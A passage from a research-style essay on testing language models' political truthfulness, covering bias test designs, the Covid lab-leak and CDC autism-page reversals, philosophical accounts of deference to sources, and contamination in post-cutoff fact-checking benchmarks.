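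Each cell would need many claims of similar difficulty. Heavily rebutted accusations against Republicans will probably be the hardest to find, since even the Starlink claim has received much less coverage than its 2020 counterpart. Claims about single counties are easier to find. PolitiFact's round-up of 2024 election claims includes some about machines in Shelby County, Tennessee, and Tarrant County, Texas. Researchers should count the rebuttals of each claim and survey readers about which party it hurts.

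Let *H* and *L* stand for heavy and light coverage, and *D* and *R* for the accused party, so that *HD* is the percentage of heavily rebutted accusations against Democrats that the model rejects. Then

coverage effect = [(*HD* + *HR*) − (*LD* + *LR*)] ÷ 2

party effect = [(*HD* + *LD*) − (*HR* + *LR*)] ÷ 2

interaction = (*HD* − *HR*) − (*LD* − *LR*).

The interaction shows whether the party gap changes with coverage. Here are three invented models:

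| Model | *HD* | *HR* | *LD* | *LR* | Coverage effect | Party effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected only by coverage | 95 | 95 | 70 | 70 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Affected only by party | 90 | 75 | 90 | 75 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Biased only on lightly rebutted claims | 95 | 95 | 80 | 60 | 25 | 10 | −20 |

A test that used only famous claims would miss the last model's bias, because the model has memorised the verdicts on them. Comparing only *HD* with *LR* would show a gap in all three models. The 2020–2024 pair is roughly this comparison for a model that knows little about Starlink. With 100 independent claims per cell and rejection rates near 80%, the standard error is about 4 points for the party effect and 8 for the interaction, so only fairly large biases would show up clearly.

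The researcher should also test true accusations and analyse them separately from false ones. Suppose a model accepts 90% of true accusations against Republicans and 30% of false ones, but only 70% and 10% of those against Democrats. With equal numbers of true and false claims, its accuracy is 80% for both parties, yet it accepts accusations against Republicans 20 percentage points more often. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) similarly distinguishes how often models err from the political direction of their errors. In its tests, which asked models questions about news articles, the content they invented leaned left even when the article came from a right-leaning source.

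The conspiracy audit by FitzGerald and colleagues includes claims that roughly fit all four cells. The chatbots were firm about the old theories on Obama's birth and on 9/11, the second of which implicates a Republican administration. Among the newer theories, they were firmer about the one accusing Democrats, on Hurricane Milton, than about the two accusing Trump or his side. Coverage alone would not explain the firm answers on the hurricane, nor would party alone explain those on 9/11, so the pattern looks most like the model that is biased only on lightly rebutted claims. But each cell has only one or two claims, and a man-made hurricane is easier to dismiss from general knowledge than a staged shooting or a rigged vote count.

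## The Covid lab-leak claim and whether following fact-checkers tracks the truth

A model that repeats a fact-checker's verdict is right whenever the fact-checker is right. The verdicts on the stolen-election and vaccine–autism claims have held up for years. The claim that Covid-19 came from a laboratory is a harder case, because PolitiFact withdrew one of its verdicts after eight months and official bodies still disagree about the virus's origin.

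### The reversals of 2021

On 15 September 2020, the virologist Li-Meng Yan told Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the Chinese government had created the Covid virus in a Wuhan laboratory and released it on purpose. Funke (2020), in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, rated her claim "Pants on Fire" for PolitiFact the next day. He relied heavily on "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", a March 2020 paper in which five virologists concluded from the virus's genome that nobody had built or deliberately altered it. Funke wrote that the genome would contain evidence if someone had.

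PolitiFact withdrew the rating on 17 May 2021, three days after 18 scientists called in the journal *Science* for a serious investigation of both natural and laboratory origins. PolitiFact's editors said that their sources had included researchers who said manipulation was impossible, and that more experts now disputed this. They removed the article from the database but left the text online as an archive. They described the claim as unsupported by evidence and in dispute, and did not rate it true.

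The editors added the same explanation to other articles, including PolitiFact's *Health misinformation site promotes conspiracy about coronavirus* (2020). But they kept the "False" rating in *No, Dr. Anthony Fauci did not fund research tied to COVID-19 'creation'* (Kim, 2021), about the man who was then the US government's best-known infectious-disease official. A copy of PolitiFact's database made early in 2021 would have Yan's claim marked as false, while a later copy should not contain it.

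Facebook changed its policy in the same month, although accounts differ on what it did. Lu and Setiawan, who open their paper on AVeriTeC with this case, write that Facebook was removing posts with the claim in April 2020 and allowed them back on 27 May 2021. Facebook's announcements give other dates. In March 2020, Clegg (2020) explained in *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* that the company left theories about the virus's origin to its fact-checking partners. If a partner rated a post false, Facebook added a warning and showed the post to fewer people, but did not take it down. It was still labelling posts rather than removing them in September, when it marked the clip of Yan's interview as false information.

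Facebook began removing claims that "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured" on 8 February 2021, when Rosen added the claim to those listed for removal in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020), a post he revised as the policy changed. Michigan Public (2021) reported the new rule the same day. Rosen announced the end of the rule on 26 May. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) is dated 27 May but places the announcement "late Wednesday", which was the 26th. Facebook therefore removed such posts for 107 days, not thirteen months.

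### Made in a laboratory or escaped from one

AFP's report also describes the rule as a ban on posts suggesting that the virus had emerged from a laboratory. That is broader than Facebook's wording, which mentioned only a man-made virus, because a laboratory could have accidentally released a natural virus it had collected from a bat. Funke had explicitly left this possibility open in the article that PolitiFact later withdrew.

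ODNI (2023), the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, defined each possibility separately in a declassified report. The first three rows below give the agencies' positions from that report, and the last row gives their positions in January 2025.

| Claim | Position of US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|
| China developed the virus as a biological weapon. | All rejected it. |
| Scientists genetically engineered the virus. | Almost all rejected it. |
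| Scientists adapted the virus, for example by passing it repeatedly through animals or cells. | Most rejected it, and some could not decide. |
| A research-related incident caused the first human infection. | Divided |

ODNI's definition of an incident covers sampling trips as well as laboratory accidents, so a researcher catching a natural virus in a bat cave would count as one. A test item that reads "Covid-19 came from a laboratory" could therefore refer to almost any row of the table. A model that answers "false" might be giving the 2020 verdict on whether the virus was engineered, when the question was about an accident.

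### Where official assessments stand

In 2023, according to ODNI, the FBI and the Department of Energy thought a laboratory-associated incident was the most likely cause. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies, favoured natural exposure to an infected animal. The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it favoured a laboratory origin with "low confidence", as FOX 5 DC's *CIA says lab leak favored as likely COVID origin* (2025) reported.

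A council memo from that month records only the CIA as having changed sides. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that obtained the memo through a lawsuit, described it in June 2026 in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. The agencies still considered both explanations plausible. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article that openly favours the laboratory explanation, adds that the Department of Energy also has low confidence in its view and the FBI has moderate confidence.

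The World Health Organization's advisory group reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread to humans from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The organisation's director-general still kept all hypotheses open because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences or the details that the WHO had requested about markets and laboratories in Wuhan (WHO, 2025). In *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature*, 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin but that certainty would require more data.

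The Trump administration has been much less cautious. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", and in June 2026 the director of national intelligence released documents under the heading *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* (ODNI, 2026). In *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*, Çebi Demir (2026) reported that the intelligence agencies had reached no definitive conclusion and that nobody had independently verified the documents.

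The dispute now extends to the paper Funke relied on. In November 2026, the director of the National Institutes of Health, Jay Bhattacharya, asked *Nature* to investigate whether Fauci and two other scientific leaders had secretly helped write the paper. Kristian Andersen, one of its five named authors, denies this in the Los Angeles Times opinion column *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026).

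Lu and Setiawan suggest that a model could reach the right verdict on the laboratory claim by recalling how the story ended. But whether the virus escaped by accident is still an open question, so a test that offers only "true" and "false" has no defensible answer for it. "Unsettled" would be a reasonable ground truth for that question, and "unsupported" for Yan's claim that scientists made the virus.

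### Why repeating a reliable source can be enough

This history doesn't by itself show that a model should judge claims for itself, because people also rely on sources. Funke relied on the virologists' paper and health officials rather than sequencing the virus himself. People who know the unemployment rate got it from a statistics agency or from someone who read the agency's figures, and hardly anyone who knows that Biden won Georgia has handled a Georgia ballot. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that we depend on other people's word as fundamentally as on perception and memory. If taking a reliable source's word could never give us knowledge, we would know very little about politics.

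There is also a practical argument for following fact-checkers. Suppose a fact-checker is right on 95% of claims and a model working alone is right on 70%. Users are then better served if the model repeats the fact-checker, at least on claims the fact-checker has covered.

The model then needs a way to pick its sources. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between experts who disagree. The novice can look at the arguments on each side, how many other experts agree, and the experts' qualifications, interests, biases, and track records. Goldman thought track records might be the best guide, because a novice can sometimes check whether a prediction came true without understanding how the expert made it.

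He was warier of counting how many experts agree. A guru's followers may believe whatever the guru believes, in which case a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. The value of a second person's agreement depends on the ratio

P(second agrees | first is right) ÷ P(second agrees | first is wrong).

A devoted follower agrees with probability 1 whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the agreement doesn't change the odds that the guru is right. If the second person agrees 95% of the time when the first is right but 50% of the time when the first is wrong, the ratio is 1.9 and the agreement nearly doubles the odds.

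A model that repeats PolitiFact, like any follower, can pass PolitiFact's knowledge on to someone who hasn't read the article, but its agreement gives no one else a reason to trust PolitiFact more. The same caution applies to the experts Funke cited. He quoted Fauci alongside the paper on the virus's origin, but according to the Los Angeles Times column, Fauci had urged the virologists to write up their early concerns for peer review. Fauci and the virologists were therefore not fully independent sources, though they may all have been right.

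### Had the virus been man-made

Robert Nozick set a stricter condition for knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Someone knows that a claim is false only if they believe it is false and would not have believed this had the claim been true. Philosophers call this second requirement the sensitivity condition, and it is the core of what Nozick meant by tracking the truth.

He added that the person has to use the same method in both situations. In his example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was fine to spare her feelings, and she would believe them. She still knows he is well, because she found out by looking at him, and looking would have revealed the illness.

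A closed-book model's method is roughly to learn from published text and give the verdict that prevails there. Once the model is trained, its answer would stay the same even if the facts changed. To test whether the answer depends on the facts, we therefore have to imagine a different history, in which people wrote different things and the developer trained the model on those.

Yan claimed that the virus is man-made. Suppose first that scientists had built it from a strain whose genome they had already published. Virologists in many countries were comparing the new virus with known ones from January 2020, and they would very probably have noticed the match. Reporters would have written about it, PolitiFact would not have rated the claim "Pants on Fire", and a model trained on the coverage would answer "true". If so, the model's actual answer of "false" is sensitive, even though the model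 only repeated what was in its training data.

Now suppose that they had used an unpublished strain and a method that leaves no trace. ODNI describes a 2017 dissertation by a student at the Wuhan Institute of Virology which showed that a standard cloning technique left no sign of modification in related coronaviruses. ODNI had no information that the institute had done any such work on the Covid-19 virus or a close ancestor. The five virologists would still have had a genome without signs of tampering. Funke would have read the same conclusion and given the same rating, and the model would answer "false" about a true claim. Neither Funke's rating nor the model's answer would therefore be sensitive.

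An escaped natural virus would be even harder to detect, because its genome would be natural. Proof would probably have to come from the laboratory's records or staff, or from spies. China has not shared the information the WHO requested about the laboratories. The WHO and its advisers had not seen other governments' intelligence reports either, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. Hart quotes an October 2023 memo in which the National Intelligence Council wrote "No specific action planned" beside the first two items on its list of unknowns about the virus's origin.

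Nozick's condition depends on which of these histories is closest to the actual one, and outsiders don't know enough about the Wuhan laboratories to say. It is easier to work with probabilities. Let *d* be the chance that fact-checkers would find out if the claim were true, and assume that they never rate a false claim true. A rating of "false" then multiplies the odds that the claim is false by

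1 ÷ (1 − *d*).

If a claim starts at even odds, a rating of "false" raises the probability that it is false to 95% when *d* is 0.95, but only to 53% when *d* is 0.1. *d* was very high for the claim that voting machines switched enough votes to decide Georgia in 2020, because the state counted the paper ballots by hand. It was much lower for the lab-leak claim, which concerned a secret event in a closed laboratory. A model that has learned only the two verdicts has no information about how much better supported one is than the other.

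Many philosophers think sensitivity is too strict a requirement for knowledge. Ernest Sosa (1999) pointed out that someone who drops a bag of rubbish down a chute seems to know that it will soon be in the basement, even though they would believe the same thing if it had snagged on the way. He proposed that a belief should instead be safe, meaning roughly that the person would not easily have held it if it were false. Much ordinary reliance on experts meets this standard, since experts need not be able to detect every remote possibility. The 2020 verdict on Yan's claim is harder to defend this way. PolitiFact said that the genome ruled out manipulation, at a time when experts had studied the virus for only a few months and had little information from Wuhan. A statement that strong could easily have been wrong, even if the virus turns out to be natural.

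### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Elizabeth Fricker argued in "Against Gullibility" (1994) that a listener should keep watching a speaker for signs of untrustworthiness and be ready to stop believing. A model that defers to a source in this way responds to changes in the source's reliability, while a model that would give the source's verdicts whatever happened to the source is only repeating them. Both models give the same answers while the source stays reliable, so researchers can tell them apart only when the source goes wrong.

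The CDC provided such a case on 19 November 2025, when it rewrote its page on autism and vaccines. The agency had long told parents there that there was no link. It now called the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" not evidence-based, on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and explained in a note that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. Kennedy, the health secretary, told *The New York Times* that he had ordered the change himself.

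PolitiFact in 2021 and later the CDC each replaced a firm denial with a statement that the evidence was in dispute, but the two cases differ greatly on Goldman's kinds of evidence. PolitiFact was responding to outside scientists who had begun to question its sources. The CDC acted on an order from a politician who had promoted a link between vaccines and autism for two decades. The large Danish studies had not been refuted, and medical bodies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics rejected the CDC's new text.

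The CDC's reasoning is also weak in itself. No study can rule out every effect, however small, so an agency could write the same sentence about almost any suspected harm.

Sensitivity gives the same result. If the MMR vaccine often caused autism, studies of hundreds of thousands of children would have shown it, so a model that follows the epidemiologists is relying on people who would have found out. But Kennedy's order would probably have produced the new CDC text whatever the studies had shown, so the page is no longer a good guide to the evidence, at least on this subject.

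When the CDC's page on autism changed on 19 November 2025, the right answer to "What does the CDC's page on autism state?" changed too, but the right answer to "Do vaccines cause autism?" stayed the same. A test that grades a model by whether it agrees with the current page would mark a correct answer to the second question wrong.

Gounder's test of the America.gov chatbot can't show how a model responded to the change. The White House launched the chatbot ten months after the CDC rewrote the page, so there are no earlier answers to compare. The chatbot is also restricted to official sources, which alone could make it adopt the CDC's wording.

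A proper comparison would ask one search-enabled model the same questions in three conditions: with the old page, with the new page, and with the new page plus an account of how Kennedy ordered the change. The last two conditions would have to use identical wording about autism research. If the account makes the model rely less on the page, the model is responding to information about the source.

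### What would count as selective deference

A closed-book test could start by asking models whose training data runs past November 2025 about the Covid and vaccine claims together. The table shows the answers that three simple strategies would produce.

| Way of answering | "Covid-19 came from a laboratory" | "Vaccines cause autism" |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the usual verdict of 2020 | False | False |
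| Adopts the US government's newest position | True | Not ruled out |
| Weighs the reliability of each source | Unsettled | False |

Answers of "unsettled" and "false" would be encouraging but not enough, because a model could have memorised both verdicts from the large amount of recent text that gives them. It could have memorised an explanation too. A model that adds that Kennedy ordered the CDC's change may have learned this from news reports, and might have trusted the page if nobody had written about the order.

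Comparing models trained on text up to different dates would not settle the matter either. A researcher could compare a DatedGPT model whose cutoff falls before May 2021 with one whose cutoff falls after it. If the later model is less certain that the laboratory claim is false, its answer has changed with the published text, but both selective deference and plain repetition of newer text would produce that result.

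Invented cases avoid the problem, since no model can have memorised a verdict on them. A researcher could describe a fictional health agency that has long denied a link between a food additive and a kidney disease, but now says one is possible. In one version, three independent research teams have just published large studies that found a link. In the other, there are no new studies, and a minister has ordered the new wording. Suppose a model accepts the agency's new position in 80% of the cases with new studies and 30% of those with the minister's order. That 50-point gap would be good evidence of selective deference. A model that follows the agency's latest statement would accept the new position about equally often in both versions.

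The studies are evidence about the additive, so part of that gap could come from their direct effect on the model's answers. To isolate the agency's role, the researcher should add a version that omits the studies and includes only whether the agency's scientists or its minister made the decision. Changing the minister's party would show whether political interference by either side makes the model less likely to accept the agency's decision, or only interference by one side. As a control, another version could have the agency change something irrelevant, such as its logo, which should not affect the answers.

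Goldman's point about followers suggests another experiment. Researchers could give a model either five articles that all rely on one study or five articles on five separate studies, with the same conclusions and similar wording in both sets. If both sets shift the model's answers equally, the model is responding to the number of articles rather than the number of independent studies. That would be a serious weakness in a model trained on the web, where one early paper or wire story can appear thousands of times.

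A model that defers selectively should also limit its distrust to the subjects on which a source has become unreliable. The rewritten autism page is a reason to doubt what the CDC publishes about vaccine safety, and perhaps about other subjects on which Kennedy has campaigned, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt the agency's weekly count of flu patients in hospital. A model that rejected both would be as indiscriminate as one that accepted both, and it would do badly on the many political claims for which an official statistic is the best evidence available.

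AlDahoul and Zaki's experiment with fake profiles offers a little evidence that models respond to a source's record. But the profiles stated that record next to the claim. A closed-book model is not told how reliable each of its training texts is, so we can infer little from the result about whether memorised verdicts come from sources that the model had any reason to prefer.

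## Claims published after training ended

A model can't have memorised verdicts on invented claims, but nobody has made those claims in real politics. Claims that first appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff, called post-cutoff claims, seem to avoid this drawback. They are real, fact-checkers have established whether each one is true, and the model can't have read the fact-checks because they were written after its cutoff. They also don't need placeholders or invented names, so each claim keeps its definite truth value.

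*DEFAME* (2024) describes ClaimReview2024+, an early test of this kind. The claims come from fact-checks published between November 2023 and January 2025, after GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023. The test's makers rewrote any claim that contained the verdict, such as one beginning "Fact Check: Image from Pakistan falsely claims". They acknowledged that some claims might concern earlier events, which the model could already know a great deal about.

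### How ClaimReview2025Q4 checks for contamination

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, measured how often this happens. To build their benchmark, ClaimReview2025Q4, they collected 901 English claims from ClaimReview records, all published between October and December 2025 and checked by signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network's code. They merged duplicates and used GPT-4o mini to filter out claims that were incomplete or gave away the verdict. For comparison, they used 491 AVeriTeC claims, none later than October 2020.

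They count a claim as contaminated for a model if the model already knows enough of the evidence that human fact-checkers used. Ordinary facts count, not only verdicts. The check has four steps:

1. The model writes a fact-checking article about the claim from memory.
2. GPT-4o mini extracts the pieces of evidence from this article and from the human fact-checker's article.
3. A program pairs each piece of human evidence with at most one piece from the model, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity.
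4. The program divides that total by the number of pieces of human evidence.

Suppose a fact-checker used four pieces of evidence. If the model's article has matches for three of them, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and nothing for the fourth, the score is

(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.6.

Dividing by the amount of human evidence means that a model can't raise its score just by writing a longer article.

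He and colleagues measured similarity in three ways. One method, METEOR, relies mainly on shared words, and the other two use small language models to compare meanings. They flagged a claim as potentially contaminated only if it reached 0.25 on METEOR and 0.6 on the other two. To choose the 0.6 threshold, they had two annotators judge 180 of the claims. At that threshold, the two meaning-based measures agreed with the annotators on 75.6% and 82.2% of claims, so either one alone would misclassify about one claim in five.

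The share of potentially contaminated claims ranged from 17.09% for GPT-5.2 to 29.30% for Qwen3.5. The last two columns give scores from a later experiment in which the models could search the web.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Potentially contaminated | Macro-F1 on these claims | Macro-F1 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.1% | 57.7 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20.1% | 61.2 | 49.9 |
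| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unknown | 20.3% | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.9% | 61.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 23.0% | 56.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Unknown | 29.3% | 57.5 | 47.2 |

Newer claims did help, with average scores on the two meaning-based measures 6 to 11 points lower than on AVeriTeC. But GPT-5.2 has fewer contaminated claims than GPT-4o mini, even though its training data ends almost two years later, so the check doesn't seem to measure only knowledge. The score probably also depends on how closely a model's writing resembles a typical fact-check. Two statements on the same subject can score as similar in meaning even if they disagree on a date or a number, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model had its facts right. Another possible explanation for Qwen3.5's high share is that its training data may run into late 2025.

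### Old facts behind new claims

On 25 December 2025, a fact-checker published a claim that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The claim was based on a true story from 2022, when Scarborough called off its display at the last minute for fear of distressing a visiting walrus. The BBC and others covered it at the time. Every model in the study, including GPT-4o mini, had enough of the evidence to exceed all three thresholds, because the story was three years old when the claim reappeared.

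Other claims are new, but a model can judge them by combining old facts. In November 2025, a rumour spread that Barron Trump, the president's youngest son, had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. He was born in March 2006, and the Constitution requires senators to be at least 30. His age makes the rumour very implausible, though it doesn't prove that he made no announcement.

He and colleagues want to know how well a system finds evidence on the web, so both claims are poor test items for them. The Barron Trump claim is a good test of political truthfulness, because a model that rejects it on the basis of his age is verifying it from other knowledge. A model that accepts the walrus story, however, may only be repeating an old news report. The contamination check puts both claims in the same group, so the 17–29% is not an estimate of how many post-cutoff claims have memorised verdicts.

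General knowledge also helps models judge many false claims about recent events. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested GPT-4o mini on 240 false claims and 40 true ones about events after its cutoff. When prompted for what it had on each claim, the model gave relevant general knowledge for 122 of the false claims and reported no reliable factual basis for 108. It was then prompted to answer as various US adults and rate how believable each claim was on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, it rated true claims 1.27 points higher than the false claims for which it had given relevant knowledge, but only 0.28 points higher than those for which it had reported no reliable basis.

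Guo and colleagues then gave the model a description of persuasion techniques common in misinformation and reminded it that using them doesn't make a claim false. On the claims with no reported factual basis, the gap grew from 0.28 to 1.66 points, although the description contained no facts about the events. A model can therefore do well on post-cutoff claims by judging their wording. The effect may be smaller with real rumours, because GPT-4o wrote all the false claims in this experiment and the true ones came from news outlets and official sources.

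### How much contamination raised scores

He and colleagues measured the effect of contamination on scores by running each model in DEFAME, a fact-checking system that searches the web, and comparing the model's results on potentially contaminated claims with its results on the rest. All six models did better on the potentially contaminated claims. The largest gap in macro-F1 was 11.34 points, for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were small enough to be due to chance.

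The rankings also differed between contaminated and uncontaminated claims. Gemini 3.0 Flash came first on the contaminated claims but fourth on the uncontaminated ones, where GPT-5.2 led. DeepSeek-V3.2 was last on the contaminated claims but second on the uncontaminated ones. However, each model had its own set of contaminated claims, so the models were ranked on different items, and only 0.3 points separated the top three on the uncontaminated claims.

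The 11.34 points are a difference between two groups of claims, which is much larger than the amount by which contamination inflates the score on the whole benchmark. Accuracy is easier to work with here, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy in each group. The largest accuracy gap was 10.88 points, for Qwen3.5, and 29.3% of its claims were potentially contaminated. Those claims therefore raised its overall accuracy by about

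0.293 × 10.88 = 3.2 points.

Even this may overstate the effect. Facts a model learned in training are often well documented, which also makes them easier to find in a web search. He and colleagues showed that the two groups of claims are similar in topic and style, but did not show that they are equally difficult. They also found that Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro switched to a new line of search less often on contaminated claims. That could be because the models had learned in training what to search for, or because the claims were simpler.

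Finally, He and colleagues tested all six models on the 154 claims that none of the three measures flagged for any model. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best macro-F1, at 55.9, and Gemini 3.0 Flash had the best accuracy, at 63.6%. Since 105 of these claims were false, a program that always answered "false" would have an accuracy of 68.2%, higher than any model's. Its macro-F1 would be about 27.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

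Most researchers use a simpler test, comparing a model's score on claims from before its cutoff with its score on later ones. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, did this with a collection of about 6,000 claims from fact-checking sites and older test sets. They compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025, and models could answer "Unknown". These are the results for four of the seven models:

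| Model | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after | "Unknown" before | "Unknown" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.91 | 64.36 | 5.59% | 9.00% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.80 | 54.23 | 8.30% | 19.25% |
| GPT-4o | 70.07 | 48.74 | 7.53% | 29.00% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.92 | 45.40 | 8.30% | 29.75% |

Yang and colleagues describe GPT-4o's fall from 70.07% to 48.74% as a loss of accuracy, but their table lists the figures as macro-F1. They also report the correlation between each model's answers and the truth, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. For GPT-4o, this correlation fell from 0.405 to −0.022, so its answers on the 2025 claims were no better than guesses.

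Results from other comparisons are mixed. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) found that most models did worse on questions about facts that had changed after their cutoffs, even when they had documents to read. He and colleagues also cite a fall in performance on VeriTaS, a benchmark that adds new claims every quarter. But in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), Quelle and Bovet saw no sudden drop for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on PolitiFact claims. In the multilingual study by Saju and colleagues, GPT-4o was about 8 points more accurate on claims from after its cutoff than on earlier ones.

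GPT-4o's training data can't explain both a 21-point fall and an 8-point rise. The studies must differ in something else, such as their claims or their scoring.

### What else changes at the cutoff

One possibility is a change in the share of false claims. Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, sampled 25 true and 25 false claims for each year from 2013 to 2023. They also took 500 claims from 2024 to test models on events after their cutoffs, but could find only 30 true ones. Suppose a model accepts 50% of true claims and rejects 85% of false ones in every year. Its accuracy in the earlier years is

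0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 85 = 67.5%.

In 2024, when only 6% of the claims are true, it is

0.06 × 50 + 0.94 × 85 = 82.9%.

The model's accuracy has risen by 15 points without any change in its ability to judge claims. Reporting results for true and false claims separately would prevent this mistake. With only 30 true claims, however, an acceptance rate near 50% has a standard error of 9 points. He and colleagues report that Fontana and colleagues found a decline after the cutoff only for true claims. A model that answers "false" to unfamiliar claims, much as Qwen3-14B did when names were masked, would produce this pattern.

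The topics of the claims can change too. Nearly a quarter of the items in RealFactBench are general facts, such as the most common human eye colour, and many of these come from test sets published before 2024. The 2025 items are probably mostly rumours and news events. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-4o answered "Unknown" on 4% of the general facts and 32% of the reported events. Some of its 21-point fall may therefore be because the later group has fewer easy general-knowledge items.

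Models often have no single, clear training cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and used a statistical method to find the dates when their scores changed abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4, whose declared cutoff is January 2025, had two such dates. Its average score, out of 2, was 1.25 on news up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the change came in September 2023, almost a year before the declared cutoff.

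Several things can cause this blurring. *AntiLeakBench* suggests that the web contains little text about an event at first, so training data covers the last few months before the cutoff thinly. *Dated Data* (2024) traces some of the mismatch to old text in newer web crawls and to problems with removing duplicates. Quelle and Bovet suggest that, conversely, later training on human feedback adds some knowledge of events after the official cutoff. Splitting the claims at the declared date then puts some thinly covered events in the "before" group, or some well-covered ones in the "after" group, and either error makes the fall look smaller.

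Developers may also train models to decline questions about recent events. Pęzik and colleagues told models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. GPT-4o declined 99% of questions about events after its break in October 2023. gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% of questions about events after its own break, though it answered very few of those questions well. If a test counts refusals as errors, the score of a model that often declines could fall sharply after its declared cutoff, even on events that its training data covers.

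### How the wording of questions affects the fall

Whether scores fall after the training cutoff can depend on how researchers write the questions, even when the source material is the same. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period for *Test of Time*, which was published at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 conference. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 1,643 questions, each needing more than five steps of reasoning, from the theorems in these papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.19 points higher on questions from papers published after the models' training cutoffs (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78).

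Zhang and colleagues then blanked out important terms in the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in. This time, scores were lower on papers published after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models on 400 of the papers, and by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three other models on an earlier collection. The team also rewrote a set of programming problems on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear fall in scores after the cutoff. The rewritten problems had the same solutions, but the fall largely disappeared.

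The researchers suggest that a copied sentence helps a model recall the original document, while a rewritten question doesn't. They tested this with 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2 7B, a model whose developers publish that data, by estimating which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of the rewritten ones. So a model's performance can show no fall after its cutoff even when the source papers were in its training data.

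The theorem questions also test a different skill. They require long derivations, which a model may be unable to do even if it remembers the paper, whereas a blank in an abstract may need only one remembered word. Most political claims are closer to the abstracts, since judging them usually depends on knowing whether something happened. A smaller experiment with multiple-choice questions about news events from Wikipedia is therefore more relevant to politics:

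| Model | Change after the cutoff, original wording | Change after the cutoff, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 points | −0.62 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 points | +2.81 points |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 points | −4.99 points |

Rewriting improved every model's result by 2 to 4 points, but GPT-4o mini still scored 5 points lower on events after its cutoff than on earlier ones. We would expect this drop if the model lacked the facts, though the later questions may also have been harder.

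### What a fall after the cutoff can prove

A fall shows that a model did worse on the later items. To attribute it to missing training data, a researcher has to rule out a change in the items, and a good way to do this is to give the same claims to a second model with a later cutoff. Imagine one model with a cutoff of October 2023 and another with a cutoff of January 2025:

| Model | Claims from 2022 | Claims from 2024 | Fall |
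|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier cutoff | 76% | 60% | 16 points |
| Later cutoff | 78% | 72% | 6 points |

Both models have training data from 2022, but only the model with the later cutoff has much from 2024. If the 2024 claims are harder by the same amount for both models, the added difficulty accounts for 6 points of the earlier-cutoff model's 16-point fall in accuracy, and missing training data accounts for the other 10. The comparison needs many claims, because with 100 from each year and accuracy near 70%, the margin of error for one model's fall is about plus or minus 13 points.

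Pairing each true claim with a false one also helps, because a model that always answers "false" then scores exactly 50%. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, used 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported cutoff among the models they tested. PayPal, for instance, replaced its chief executive, Alex Chriss, with Enrique Lores in March. For each fact, they wrote one claim with the old value and one with the new. Without web search, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemma 4 and four other models were right on 45.7% to 58.4% of the claims they judged, about the same as guessing.

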